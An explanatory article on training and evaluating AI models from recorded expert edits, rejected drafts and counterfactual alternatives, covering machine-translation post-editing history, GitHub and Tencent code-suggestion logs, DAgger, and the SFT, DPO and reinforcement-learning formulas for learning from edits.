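# Training and Supervising AI with Recorded Expert Corrections and Rejected Drafts

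## What a recorded correction is and where the practice comes from

People who use AI systems for professional work often change what the system writes before they rely on it. A doctor might fix a dose in a discharge summary, or a programmer might delete half of a suggested function. If the software saves both the draft and the person's changes, developers can later use them to train or test the model. Researchers call this learning from user edits or, in translation, learning from post-edits. The practice is much older than today's language models. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, was doing it with punched cards in 1958.

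### What a record contains

A correction record stores a task and its context, the AI's draft, and what a person did with the draft. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) uses almost exactly this form. It defines context broadly. For an assistant that drafts emails, context includes the user's prompt, the open document and even the calendar. If the user changes nothing, the paper calls this an empty edit, so an accepted draft leaves a record too.

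Some records also include an explicit verdict (accepted, changed, or rejected), a written reason, or a counterfactual alternative, which is what the expert says should have been produced or done instead in the same situation. Robotics researchers collect these alternatives as labels for the action a robot should have taken.

The way people record their judgement of a text affects how much a developer can learn from it. *Bridging the Gap*, a survey by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues of human feedback on generated text, gives the example of a Portuguese sentence that praises Portuguese food as the best in the world. The machine's English version is "The worst food in the world are Portuguese". One person might score it 0.7. Another might replace "worst" with "best" and "are" with "is". The developer learns very little about the error from the score, but the edit shows which words reversed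 the meaning or broke the grammar, and how to fix them.

In a hospital, an AI system drafts a discharge summary containing the line "Continue metoprolol 50 mg once daily after discharge", and the doctor changes the dose to "25 mg twice daily". Metoprolol is a drug for high blood pressure and heart conditions. Patients usually take its long-acting form once a day and its short-acting form twice. A full record of this correction might look as follows (the context, reason and alternative are invented).

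| Part | In this case |
|---|---|
| Context | The instruction to write a summary, the ward's medication list, an old clinic letter |
| Draft | "Continue metoprolol 50 mg once daily after discharge" |
| Verdict | Changed |
| Edited version | "Continue metoprolol 25 mg twice daily after discharge" |
| Written reason | "The clinic letter is out of date; the ward list is right" |
| Counterfactual alternative | The ward's schedule, plus a warning that the two documents disagree |

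If the hospital keeps only the signed summary, the metoprolol line looks no different from the lines the doctor never changed. Nobody can see that the model got the schedule wrong but the total daily dose right (50 mg either way), which is a much smaller error than a tenfold overdose.

Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) observe in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* that translation businesses typically publish the corrected text and discard the raw machine output. Anyone who later trains on the corrected text treats it as just another reference translation, although it was also a judgement about what the machine had got wrong. In their training data, editors had left 5,263 of 9,290 English–Russian examples (56.7%) unchanged, compared with 448 of 7,000 English–German examples (6.4%). A developer who had only the final texts could not tell which system's output had needed correcting more often.

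The context, meaning what the model was given when it wrote the draft, is just as easy to discard. When a doctor corrects a schedule in a draft, the right schedule may have been on the ward list in the model's input, so the model could have written the correct line. But if the patient mentioned the schedule to the doctor in the corridor, no model could have worked it out from the documents. The edit is identical in both cases, so someone has to compare it with the model's input to tell them apart. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), a study of clinicians' changes to AI-drafted notes, calls the first kind of edit grounded and the second ungrounded.

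### How a model can use one

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the context and the text so far. All training works by changing these probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. After "Continue metoprolol", a model might assign 0.6 to "50" and 0.3 to "25" (invented numbers). The software then either picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

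Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of a target text in its context. Training on the doctor's version makes "25 mg twice daily" more likely when the notes look like these, but it does not use the draft.

A preference pair requires the draft as well as the correction, because it consists of two outputs for the same task, one of them marked as better. An edit supplies both, with the doctor's line preferred to the model's. Developers can train directly on such pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which widens the probability gap between the better output and the worse one.

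In reinforcement learning (RL), the model being trained, called the policy, writes new outputs, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer is often a reward model, a second model trained on many human judgements to predict the score a person would give. A reward model is useful because a doctor's correction covers only one draft. After some training, the policy will write other drafts that no doctor has reviewed, such as "50 mg twice daily", which doubles the dose. The reward model estimates how the doctor would have judged them.

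One edit can provide training data for all of these methods. Misra and colleagues point out that the edited version is a target for SFT, the two versions form a preference pair, and the amount of change is a penalty that RL can try to reduce. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers now combine such methods. SFT teaches format and the basics of following instructions. Preference training deals with style and with tastes that are hard to put into words. RL with automatic checks then improves the model on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can verify the answer. Doctors' edits are worth keeping largely because no program can verify a discharge summary.

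### Whose judgement it is

The doctor who signs the summary is responsible for it. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a project on code completion at the Chinese company Tencent, calls such people "accountable stakeholders". In its case they are programmers, who keep repairing a suggestion because the code has to work. Misra and colleagues similarly argue that a developer can assume users' edits are of reasonable quality because users need the result themselves, whereas comparisons by hired annotators typically require a quality check.

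That seems right but incomplete, because the doctor is trying to finish the summary and get to the next patient, not to teach the model. A busy doctor corrects what could do harm and leaves clumsy sentences alone. Misra and colleagues also allow that an edited version may still be far from the best one. So a change to a sentence is stronger evidence that it was faulty than the lack of a change is that it was good.

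Ordinary users have less at stake and often know less. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) examined about 148,000 star ratings that eBay shoppers had given to product titles translated from English into Spanish. Half of the titles had five stars. When three bilingual annotators re-rated 1,000 titles, their average ratings showed no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1). The annotators hardly agreed with one another either, so some of the mismatch came from the task itself, since product titles are mostly strings of keywords. But shoppers may also have been rating the photograph or the whole purchase. Training on the star ratings brought no significant improvement, while training on clicks did. A shopper searching for a bicycle lock has a reason to click on a matching title but no comparable reason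 to rate a translation carefully.

Politeness is another problem. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained small models nightly on the attempts that users seemed to approve of, judging by their reactions. In a customer-service test where the customer could not see whether the agent had really done the task, 80% of the attempts chosen for training were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for. The customers were simulated, so 80% is not an estimate for real ones, but no user's reaction can convey information the user doesn't have. Silence is also ambiguous. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) separates whether a user liked an answer from whether the user bothered to respond at all, since a signal such as copying the answer reflects both.

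The great advantage of paid annotators is that they answer the question the developer asks. A developer can give three people the same draft and a written guide, and measure how often they agree. But annotators have no stake in the answer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task and then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of short video clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair. The researchers assumed that one answer in ten was random.

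Paid annotators can be experts. Jeong and colleagues hired 11 nurse practitioners to check edits to hospital summaries, and they spent 22.5 hours on 75 judgements, an average of 18 minutes each. An edit that a doctor makes during ordinary work costs the developer almost nothing by comparison, because the hospital has already paid for it.

### From punched cards to deployment logs

The practice began with translators. According to Hutchins (2001), it was already clear when the first conference on machine translation met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in June 1952 that good translation by machine alone was practically impossible, and that a human would have to work on the text before or after the computer. Work done afterwards became known as post-editing.

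RAND used post-editing as a source of data. *Research Methodology for Machine Translation* (Edmundson and Hays, 1958) describes how an IBM 704 computer printed Russian physics articles as a word-by-word list, with a main English equivalent and some alternatives beside each Russian form. A posteditor who disliked the main equivalent wrote down the code of a better one, or a new word. Keypunch operators transferred these marks to cards. Analysts then counted how often posteditors had preferred each equivalent and moved the favourites to the top of the glossary for the next cycle. The records included the context, draft and edit, and people did the work that a training algorithm does now.

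RAND also ran into some of the difficulties with this practice. In later cycles, posteditors were told to accept the first equivalent as often as possible. This saved labour but made it harder to know whether an accepted word was the best choice or merely tolerable. In the procedure Hays (1960) describes in *Linguistic Research at the RAND Corporation*, analysts check surprising marks against the text before changing the glossary, because "posteditors do make errors".

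It took decades to automate the loop from a translator's corrections back to the translation system. In *Automated Postediting of Documents* (1994), Knight and Chander imagined a program that would watch a human posteditor, notice recurring errors and begin to fix them. They knew of no such program that would work across translation systems and subjects. Twenty years later, Denkowski, Dyer and Lavie noted in *Learning from Post-Editing* (2014) that a translator's corrections could still take weeks or months to reach the model. Their system updated after every sentence, though they tested it mostly with existing translations in place of live corrections. Two research projects of the same period, CasMaCat and MateCat, adapted translation systems to post-edits as they came in. *Incremental Adaptation of NMT for Professional Post-editors* (2019) tested the idea on neural systems with experienced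 professionals.

Shivaswamy and Joachims developed a general theory of learning from corrections in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012). In coactive learning, the system presents a result and the user returns one that is somewhat better, but not necessarily the best possible. For example, if a search engine lists pages A, B, C and D and the user clicks on B and D, the user would apparently have preferred the order B, D, A, C, though some page further down might have been better still. The system represents each result by numerical features and gives each feature a weight. After every round, it moves the weights towards the features of the user's version and away from those of its own.

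Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that this is enough under two conditions. The value of a result to the user must be a weighted sum of its features, and each correction must close at least some fixed fraction of the gap between the result shown and the best possible one. The system's average shortfall then shrinks towards zero, even though the system never sees a perfect answer or a score. The guaranteed upper limit on that shortfall halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. If users close a tenth of the gap instead of half, the limit is five times as high. Corrections that close less than the required fraction add to the limit, and a steady stream of them can keep it from shrinking to zero.

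Shivaswamy and Joachims checked whether real people's actions meet the condition, using data on 16 students searching with Google. The preferred ranking they rebuilt from the students' clicks was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. This was a small study of web search, and the result might not hold for a doctor's edits. Still, the theory explains why a correction can be useful without being ideal.

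Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's choices between outputs instead of their corrections. Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to compare clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and stored each pair with the contractor's choice, leaving out pairs that the contractor could not compare. They fitted a reward model to the stored choices and trained the policy against it. People judged less than 1% of the system's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. ChatGPT's success later made the method famous. An RLHF annotator may have to choose between two bad outputs, whereas a post-editor, as Berger and colleagues stress, creates a better one.

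Recent work draws more on deployment logs, the records that products accumulate as people use them. The eBay experiment was an early case, and by 2026 the sources were far more varied. Dong and colleagues train models to produce the code that programmers finally leave in place, and the share of suggestions accepted in Tencent's product rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) treats follow-up messages as corrections, for example when a user asks for yes or no, gets a sentence, and repeats the instruction. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes models that predict emoji reactions and requests for a new answer, but says that how to use such signals well in RL is an open question.

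Much of the interest comes from the fact that expert annotation is expensive, while logs accumulate anyway. But most logs stay inside the companies that own the products. Jeong and colleagues had access to 30,000 real patient encounters from a commercial product, but found no public collection of clinicians' edits, so they built a partly synthetic one for their training experiments. Similarly, Misra and colleagues tested their methods on simulated users.

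## How corrections, rejections and alternatives are recorded

Companies already hold large amounts of finished professional work, such as signed summaries, published translations and approved code. GitHub, the code-hosting company, tried to train a model on finished code alone, and it did not work. This is one reason to also record how people arrive at their results.

### What finished work leaves out

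In February 2025 GitHub added next edit suggestions to Copilot, its AI programming assistant. Copilot could already insert code at the cursor, and the new feature predicts the next change a programmer will want to make. For example, when a programmer renames a function, Copilot offers to update the nearby lines that use the old name.

GitHub first trained the model on its own pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers submit for colleagues to review. A pull request resembles a record of editing because it shows each changed passage before and after. But the resulting model tended not to change unfinished code or the line the programmer was typing, and it often made no changes at all. It performed worse than an ordinary language model without the extra training.

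GitHub blamed four gaps in the data. Pull requests show the final code but not the intermediate edits. They don't show the order of the edits, so a model can't learn when to make a change. They contain almost no cases where the right action was to leave the code alone, and they omit the rewrites that programmers began and abandoned. Oddly, data with so few examples of leaving code alone produced a timid model, and GitHub doesn't explain why. Perhaps a model trained only on reviewed code hasn't learned how to handle a half-written line.

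GitHub then recorded editing sessions of volunteers inside the company. Training on a small set of carefully chosen sessions produced better models than training on a larger, less selective set, including the first model to beat the ordinary models.

Programmers now complained of too many suggestions. GitHub added more "no-edit" examples and made the model show a suggestion only when it was likely to be useful. The May 2025 release showed suggestions 18.8% less often than the previous version, and the acceptance rate rose by 23.2%. If that rate is the share of displayed suggestions that were accepted, programmers accepted about as many as before (0.812 × 1.232 ≈ 1.00) and saw fewer unwanted ones.

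The same problem came back when GitHub extended the feature to distant parts of a file. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes how the team replayed recorded sessions and turned every cursor movement into a training example. Colleagues who tried the model found that it suggested jumps too often, because the data held far fewer examples of staying put. The team added examples of staying put, such as moments when a programmer was halfway through typing a name, and the model got better at both jumping and staying. Such moments are easy to leave out of a log because they involve no jump.

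Developers can also infer rejections that nobody recorded. *NES* (2025), a paper on a separate system for predicting edits, uses a language model to judge whether each recorded edit follows from the ones before it. If the programmer has moved on to another task, the edit was unpredictable, so the example is used to train models to make no suggestion. One small model correctly made no suggestion in 1.9% of test cases before training and 89.4% afterwards. However, no programmer said that a suggestion would have been unwelcome at those moments. The researchers inferred it, and they built their test cases by the same method.

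### What goes into a log

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the fields in 66,329 records from a large technology company. Each record holds the code before the suggestion, the suggestion, the time it took to appear, and whether the programmer accepted it and how much of it. It also holds any changes the programmer made to an accepted suggestion before the next one appeared, and the code they wrote between the two suggestions. Without these two fields, a suggestion that the programmer accepted and then rewrote would count as a success.

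The company did not disclose which version of the model had written each suggestion, so the researchers used the version of the editing software as a rough substitute. Developers who want to train on such records need the model version, because a correction may fix a mistake that the current model no longer makes.

What a log contains also depends on permission. GitHub had already trained on Microsoft employees' interactions and seen acceptance rates rise in several programming languages. On 24 April, under its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), it began using data from people on individual plans unless they opt out. The data include the suggestions they accept or modify, the surrounding code, file names, and how they navigate a project. GitHub excludes customers on business and enterprise plans, so its new records will come disproportionately from people working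 independently.

### How Tencent turns keystrokes into training examples

Before an editing log can be turned into training examples, someone has to decide where each correction begins and ends. Echo, Tencent's code-completion project, has the most detailed public account of how to do this.

In a hypothetical example, a programmer's file has the line `def average(scores):` above the cursor and `print(average(marks))` below it. The model proposes `return sum(scores) / len(scores)`, which crashes if the list of scores is empty. The programmer rejects it and writes two lines that return zero for an empty list, followed by the division.

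Echo uses the text before and after the cursor as two fixed anchors. It treats the edit as unfinished while both anchors are still in the file and the cursor stays between them. It treats the edit as finished when the programmer starts editing a different file, or changes or deletes one of the anchors. It then extracts everything between the anchors, here the check for an empty list and the division.

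The extracted code is often too long for a suggestion, since a programmer may write thirty lines before leaving the gap, and those would take too long to read. A language model therefore trims the code to the single step the programmer needed when the suggestion appeared, short enough to check in seconds. The model is instructed that it may cut and tidy the code but not change the logic. In the example, it might keep only the check for an empty list.

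A language model then compares the trimmed code with its context. Echo discards the example if it contains code when the context calls for none (say, because the programmer was deleting things), or if it contains no code when the context calls for some. Echo also removes code with syntax errors, inconsistent variables, passwords or personal data.

The last step is to balance the examples. With a training set of 50,000, the best mixture had one empty example, where the right output is nothing, for every ten with code. With more empty examples, the model made too few suggestions. Dong and colleagues also included fewer trivial completions, such as closing brackets, and more medium-length ones. They gave less weight to text to which a language model assigned very low probability, since it often came from people pasting in large blocks.

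These filters probably remove a lot of bad data. They may also remove some of the most valuable corrections, because code that a language model rates as unlikely is sometimes code that only the programmer knew was right.

Echo then applies supervised fine-tuning to the final code, given the text on either side. It does not train on the rejected proposal, so the training example would be identical if the programmer had written the same lines with no suggestion on the screen. Dong and colleagues argue that a correction is more informative than ordinary code because it exposes what the model did not know, but their training formula contains only the context and the final code. The log does record exactly when somebody needed the code, and it gives Echo access to unpublished private work.

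The 50,000 examples are a tiny part of what was available. More than 10,000 people used the product each day and made an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million requests a day. Among programmers at Tencent Cloud, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. A model can raise its acceptance rate by making only safe suggestions, but the share of all code that came from the AI also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%.

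The team kept refining the pipeline's extraction, trimming, checking and balancing during those months, so it is unclear from the monthly figures how much of the gain came from the programmers' corrections and how much from better engineering. Among users outside the company, acceptance rose from 25.01% to 37.55% and the AI's share of the code rose from 36.05% to 40.58%, with gains in every major programming language. So the model had not merely learned the habits of Tencent's own staff. Dong and colleagues do not report whether they ran the old and new models side by side for comparable users. Such a test would have made the comparison stronger.

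They acknowledge that the code a programmer leaves behind may be a quick hack to get past a problem. Nothing in the log distinguishes such a hack from a considered solution.

### Paying experts to edit

A developer who pays experts can ask them to say what was wrong. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) hired professional writers to edit fiction and creative non-fiction by three language models. They took published paragraphs, mostly from *The New Yorker*, and had a language model turn each into a writing instruction. The three models wrote 1,057 paragraphs from these instructions, averaging 205 words each.

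To decide what kinds of faults to record, the researchers gave 200 paragraphs to eight writers, who labelled each problem in their own words. This produced 50 labels, many of which meant the same thing. For instance, two writers used "Show don't tell" and "Unnecessary because implied" for the same problem. The researchers merged the labels into seven categories and kept a category only if at least four writers had contributed to it.

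| Category | Share of edits | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | 28% | "the sky seemed to hover" | "the sky hovered" |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% | "his words slurring together like a sloppy melody" | "His words started to slur" |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | 18% | "cast long shadows over the desolate landscape" | "cast a long shadow" |
| Cliché | 17% | "settled over her like a heavy blanket" | "This time, though, she was alone" |
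| Purple prose | 17% for the last three together | "a residue of weary resilience" | "She cried without relief" |
| Lack of specificity and detail | | "a series of whispered concerns" | "a tear in a tendon, a sprain, a knock" |
| Tense inconsistency | | "began to drift" | "drifted" |

Eighteen writers then edited the whole collection. In the editing software, they could select any passage, type a replacement in a pop-up window and choose a category for the edit. They could make any number of edits and undo them. The software saved every edit in order, so the record shows how each paragraph developed. The record also keeps each change separate and gives a reason for it, which a pair of original and final texts does not. Jeong and colleagues similarly divide clinicians' changes to medical notes into atomic edits, the smallest changes that serve a single purpose.

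The writers made 8,035 edits, nearly eight per paragraph. About three quarters replaced a passage, 18% deleted one, and 8% added something. The writers chose "Other" ten times, so the seven categories covered nearly everything they wanted to fix. They earned $100 for a batch of 25 paragraphs, which typically took three hours, so each paragraph cost $4 and took about seven minutes. That is affordable for a collection of this size but not for the millions of drafts that a popular product generates. Chakrabarty and colleagues later used such edits to build a reward model.

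Each writer also scored every paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The writers used the scale differently. One gave the unedited paragraphs a median score of 7 and another a median of 2, so the researchers rescaled each person's scores before comparing them. On the new scale, the unedited non-fiction averaged about 5 and the unedited fiction 4.5, with no significant difference between the three models.

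These scores can be used to test whether the amount of editing indicates a draft's quality. Paragraphs with an initial score of 2 received 10.2 edits on average, and those with a score of 10 received 2.4. But the correlation between the initial score and the amount of changed text was only −0.31, where −1 would mean that better paragraphs always needed proportionally less change. A developer who has only the edits can therefore estimate quality only roughly.

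The scores after editing are harder to trust, because the writers were scoring their own edits. A separate comparison gives better evidence that the edits helped. In it, writers from the project preferred paragraphs edited by another writer over those edited by a language model, and preferred both over the unedited originals.

### Asking what should have been done

Writers can see a whole paragraph before they change it, but a robot or a game-playing program makes decisions in sequence, and each one affects the situations it faces next. An expert who only demonstrates good performance never shows it how to recover from its own mistakes.

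Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) analyze the problem mathematically in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a program learns from an expert's demonstrations and makes a mistake with probability ε (epsilon) in situations like those the expert encountered. After a mistake, it may be in a situation the expert never faced, and it may then go wrong at every remaining step. Over T steps, the program has T chances to make such a mistake, and each one can lead to mistakes on up to T steps, so the expected number of mistakes can be as high as T × ε × T, or T²ε. With a mistake rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, this limit is 10 mistakes.

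DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) remedies this by collecting the missing counterfactual alternatives. The expert performs the task once, and the program learns to copy the expert. Then the program performs the task, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the action they would have taken. The researchers add these labels to all the earlier data, retrain the program and repeat.

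After enough rounds, the program has learned from the situations it gets into. Suppose its mistake rate in those situations is ε, and each mistake adds a cost of at most u when the expert takes over afterwards. The expected extra cost is then at most uTε. With the same numbers and u equal to 1, the limit is 0.1 instead of 10. If even an expert cannot recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

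Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the kart could fall off the track, with a person supplying the correct steering. Adding more demonstrations did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 labelled images each. In a version of Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning algorithm, the program that learned from demonstrations kept getting stuck against obstacles because the expert had always jumped well before reaching them. Programs trained with DAgger also got stuck, but the expert then labelled those positions, and the programs learned to get out.

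The third test was closer to language. A program read handwritten words one letter at a time and used its guess at the previous letter to help identify the next. It identified 83.6% of letters correctly when trained with the correct previous letter always supplied, and 85.5% when trained with DAgger. The gain was modest, probably because only a small part of the program's input depended on its earlier guesses.

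Edited AI drafts share some of DAgger's advantage, because the mistakes in them are the model's own. But an editor usually returns a clean text, which shows the model what it should have written from the start but not how to continue after a mistake. To teach that, someone would have to stop the model partway and ask the expert what to do next.

Another way to get alternatives is to change the situation. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked workers on an online platform to rewrite positive film reviews as negative ones and negative reviews as positive ones. The workers had to keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. In one revision, "one of the worst ever scenes" became "one of the wildest ever scenes", and the rating went from three stars to eight. Each revision took about five minutes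 and cost 65 cents.

Classifiers trained on the original reviews often relied on the wrong words. One simple classifier associated "horror" with bad reviews and "romantic" with good ones. It classified about 80% of the original reviews correctly but only 51% of the revised ones, no better than guessing, because the workers had changed the opinion and left the genre alone. Training it on 1,700 original reviews and their revised versions raised its accuracy to 83.7% on the originals and 87.3% on the revisions. Doubling the number of original reviews instead brought it to only 54.3% on the revisions, so the improvement did not come from having more data. BERT, a larger language model, scored 82.2% on the revisions when trained on the original reviews alone, and adding the revised versions raised that to 95.1%.

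An expert could do the same for the discharge summary by changing only the dose on the ward list and then writing the new correct line. A model that copies doses from the old clinic letter would get at least one of the two versions wrong.

The method depends on the editor's thoroughness. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) shows that the benefit shrinks when a text contains several real signs of the right answer and people change only a few of them. If workers nearly always swap an adjective and leave sarcasm alone, sarcasm appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, and a model can learn to ignore it. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, also found minimal edits too simple and generated looser rewrites by machine, which in some settings improved classifiers more than the human revisions did. However,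 small edits were meant to make clear which change mattered, and larger rewrites make that harder to tell.

### Silence, haste and bad timing

People often give no verdict on an AI's help while they are working. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) examined 398 unprompted offers of help from an AI assistant to programmers. The programmers engaged with 212 of the offers (53.3%), and 48 (12.1%) were disruptions. The programmers ignored or did not notice the remaining 138 (34.7%). A log that stores only acceptances would not show whether an offer was ignored, unnoticed or disruptive.

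A programming interface that Microsoft wrote for its code editor, VS Code, separates some of these cases by recording whether the user explicitly accepted a suggestion, explicitly rejected it, or ignored it. For an ignored suggestion, it also records whether the user typed something different and whether a newer suggestion replaced it. Typing something different is at least weak evidence against a suggestion, but if a newer one replaced it a moment later, the user may never have read it.

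Even a clear rejection may be due to a suggestion's timing rather than its content. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study with 229 offers of help, found that programmers were most receptive at natural breaks, such as when they were about to submit finished work. They often found offers intrusive when they were concentrating. The study was small, and only 8 of its 18 machines were still active on the last day. If a programmer dismisses correct code because it was offered at a bad moment, and the log records only the dismissal, training on that record teaches the model that the code was wrong.

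Jiang and colleagues found a similar problem on a much larger scale. In their data, programmers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had accepted many before, if their project had a high acceptance rate, and if suggestions came less often. A simple neural network using features like these predicted acceptance with 92.2% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections. None of the significant features describes what the suggested code does. Programmers may still have considered the quality of the code, since a history of accepting suggestions may reflect work that the model is good at. But a model trained on the raw verdicts could learn who tends to accept suggestions rather than which suggestions are good.

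An unedited draft is just as ambiguous. Three of the writers whom Chakrabarty and colleagues hired edited the same 50 paragraphs, averaging 9.4, 6.3 and 6.0 edits per paragraph. In one paragraph, one writer called the phrase "an unsettling sense of mystery that gnawed at me" purple prose and deleted it, another called it a cliché and rewrote it, and the third left it alone. All three were professionals, with as much time as they wanted and instructions to improve the text. If the third writer's version were the only record, the phrase would look like approved writing.

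A user at work may accept a draft without reading it. A doctor who signs a summary without changing it may have checked every line or only glanced at the medication list. The time the draft spent on the screen can rule out a careful reading in some cases, since nobody can read two pages in four seconds, but a long delay might only mean that the doctor was interrupted. To find out how many unedited drafts were correct, a hospital would have to ask another doctor to check a sample of them.

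## Three ways to train on an edited draft

A draft the user edited is more informative than one left unchanged, because developers can use a single correction for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Misra and colleagues analyzed all three in one mathematical framework to compare what a model learns from the same edits under each method.

The formulas below use x for the context, y for the draft and y′ (read "y prime") for the edited version. π(y | x) is the probability that the policy π assigns to text y given context x. Logarithms are natural, and n is the number of correction records.

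### The text, the pair and the cost

Supervised fine-tuning minimises this loss:

L_SFT = −(1/n) Σ log π(y′ | x)

The sign Σ means a sum over all n records. The logarithm of 1 is 0, and smaller probabilities have increasingly negative logarithms, so the loss shrinks as the edited versions become more likely. The logarithm of a text's probability is a sum with one term per token. In the earlier invented example, the model gave "25" a probability of 0.3, which adds −log 0.3 = 1.20 to the loss. A word the model already gave a probability near 1, such as "discharge", adds almost nothing. Training therefore acts mostly on the words the doctor changed, even though the draft isn't in the formula.

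DPO uses both versions, plus a frozen copy of the model from before training, called the reference model (π₀). For any text, the log-ratio log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] measures how much more likely the text has become since training began. The loss for one pair is:

L_DPO = −log σ( β × ( log [π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)] − log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] ) )

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β (beta) is a positive number that the developer chooses. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes β times the log-ratio as the implicit reward that the model assigns to a text. The expression inside σ is then the margin, which is the edited version's implicit reward minus the draft's.

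Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios and the margin are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the doctor's line and −3 for the draft. The doctor's line is now about 7.4 times as likely as before (e²), and the draft about one-twentieth as likely. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss falls to −log σ(0.5) = 0.474. A pair has less effect on training as its margin grows, because its gradient is scaled by 1 − σ(margin), which has dropped here from 0.5 to 0.38. The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios, so −1 and −6 would give the same loss, although both lines would have become less likely.

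The edit cost measures how much the expert changed the draft. Misra and colleagues use the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. They count in words and divide by the length of the draft. The doctor changed "50" to "25" and "once" to "twice", which is 2 words out of 8, so the edit cost is 0.25.

Reinforcement learning needs a model f that predicts the edit cost of new drafts, much as a reward model predicts a score. Misra and colleagues fit it by regression, choosing the f that minimises the average squared error over the records:

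(1/n) Σ ( f(x, y) − c )²

where c is the recorded cost. If f predicts 0.40 for the metoprolol draft, the error is 0.15 and that record adds 0.0225 to the sum. Training then looks for the policy with the lowest average value of

f(x, y) + β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

over drafts y that the policy writes itself. The added term is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. This is the practical difference from DPO, which, as *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) notes, trains on a fixed set of pairs.

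Because f has learned only from edits to the old model's drafts, it may wrongly predict a low cost for some of the drafts the policy produces. In their theory, Misra and colleagues guard against this with pessimism. They consider every cost function that fits the records about as well as the best one, and assign the policy the highest cost that any of them predicts. They admit that this is impractical to compute in general, and they never trained the reinforcement learning version.

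Other researchers have used simpler rewards based on how close a new output is to a stored target. The code-editing system in *NES* receives 1 for matching the target edit exactly, partial credit for a sufficiently similar edit, and −1 for anything else. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses 1 − D/n, where D is the Levenshtein distance in characters and n is the length of the longer text. Partial credit is useful because a model that never matches the target exactly would otherwise receive the same reward on every attempt and have nothing to learn from.

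### How users are supposed to edit

To prove anything about learning from edits, one has to assume something about the people who make them. Misra and colleagues start by defining the best policy, π*. It is the one that minimises the users' average edit cost plus the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which works out as:

π*(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × e^(−c(x, y)/β)

where c(x, y) is the average cost when users edit y. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write the faulty metoprolol line and the correct one. The faulty line costs 0.25 on average. The correct one costs 0.05, because some doctors will tinker with anything. With β at 0.1, the best policy writes the correct line e^(0.20/0.1) = e², or about 7.4 times, as often as the faulty one.

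The main assumption is what Misra and colleagues call the balance equation:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

where q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that a user who receives y turns it into y′. In the example, if 74% of doctors who receive the faulty line turn it into the correct one, then 10% of doctors who receive the correct line turn it into the faulty one. So the assumption allows for harmful edits, but it fixes how common they are.

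This is enough to justify DPO on edits, even though developers usually apply DPO to two outputs that the model wrote and a person compared, and in an edit record the user wrote one of the two. DPO rests on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one output to another is σ of the difference between their scores. A record with both metoprolol lines can arise in only two ways. Either the model wrote the faulty line and the doctor corrected it, or the model wrote the correct line and the doctor replaced it with the faulty one. If the model writes both lines equally often, the balance equation makes the first case 7.4 times as common as the second, so the correct line is the edited version in 7.4 out of every 8.4 such records, or 88%. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same figure, σ(0.20/0.1) = σ(2), if a text's score is minus its cost divided by β.

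The published derivation omits the division by β and arrives at σ(0.20), which is only 0.55. This error doesn't change which line wins, but it matters for DPO, whose loss has its own β. Under the balance equation as stated, DPO's target is exactly the best policy only if that β is 1. If it is 0.1, the target gaps between log-ratios are ten times too large. Misra and colleagues tried 0.1 and 0.5 in their experiments.

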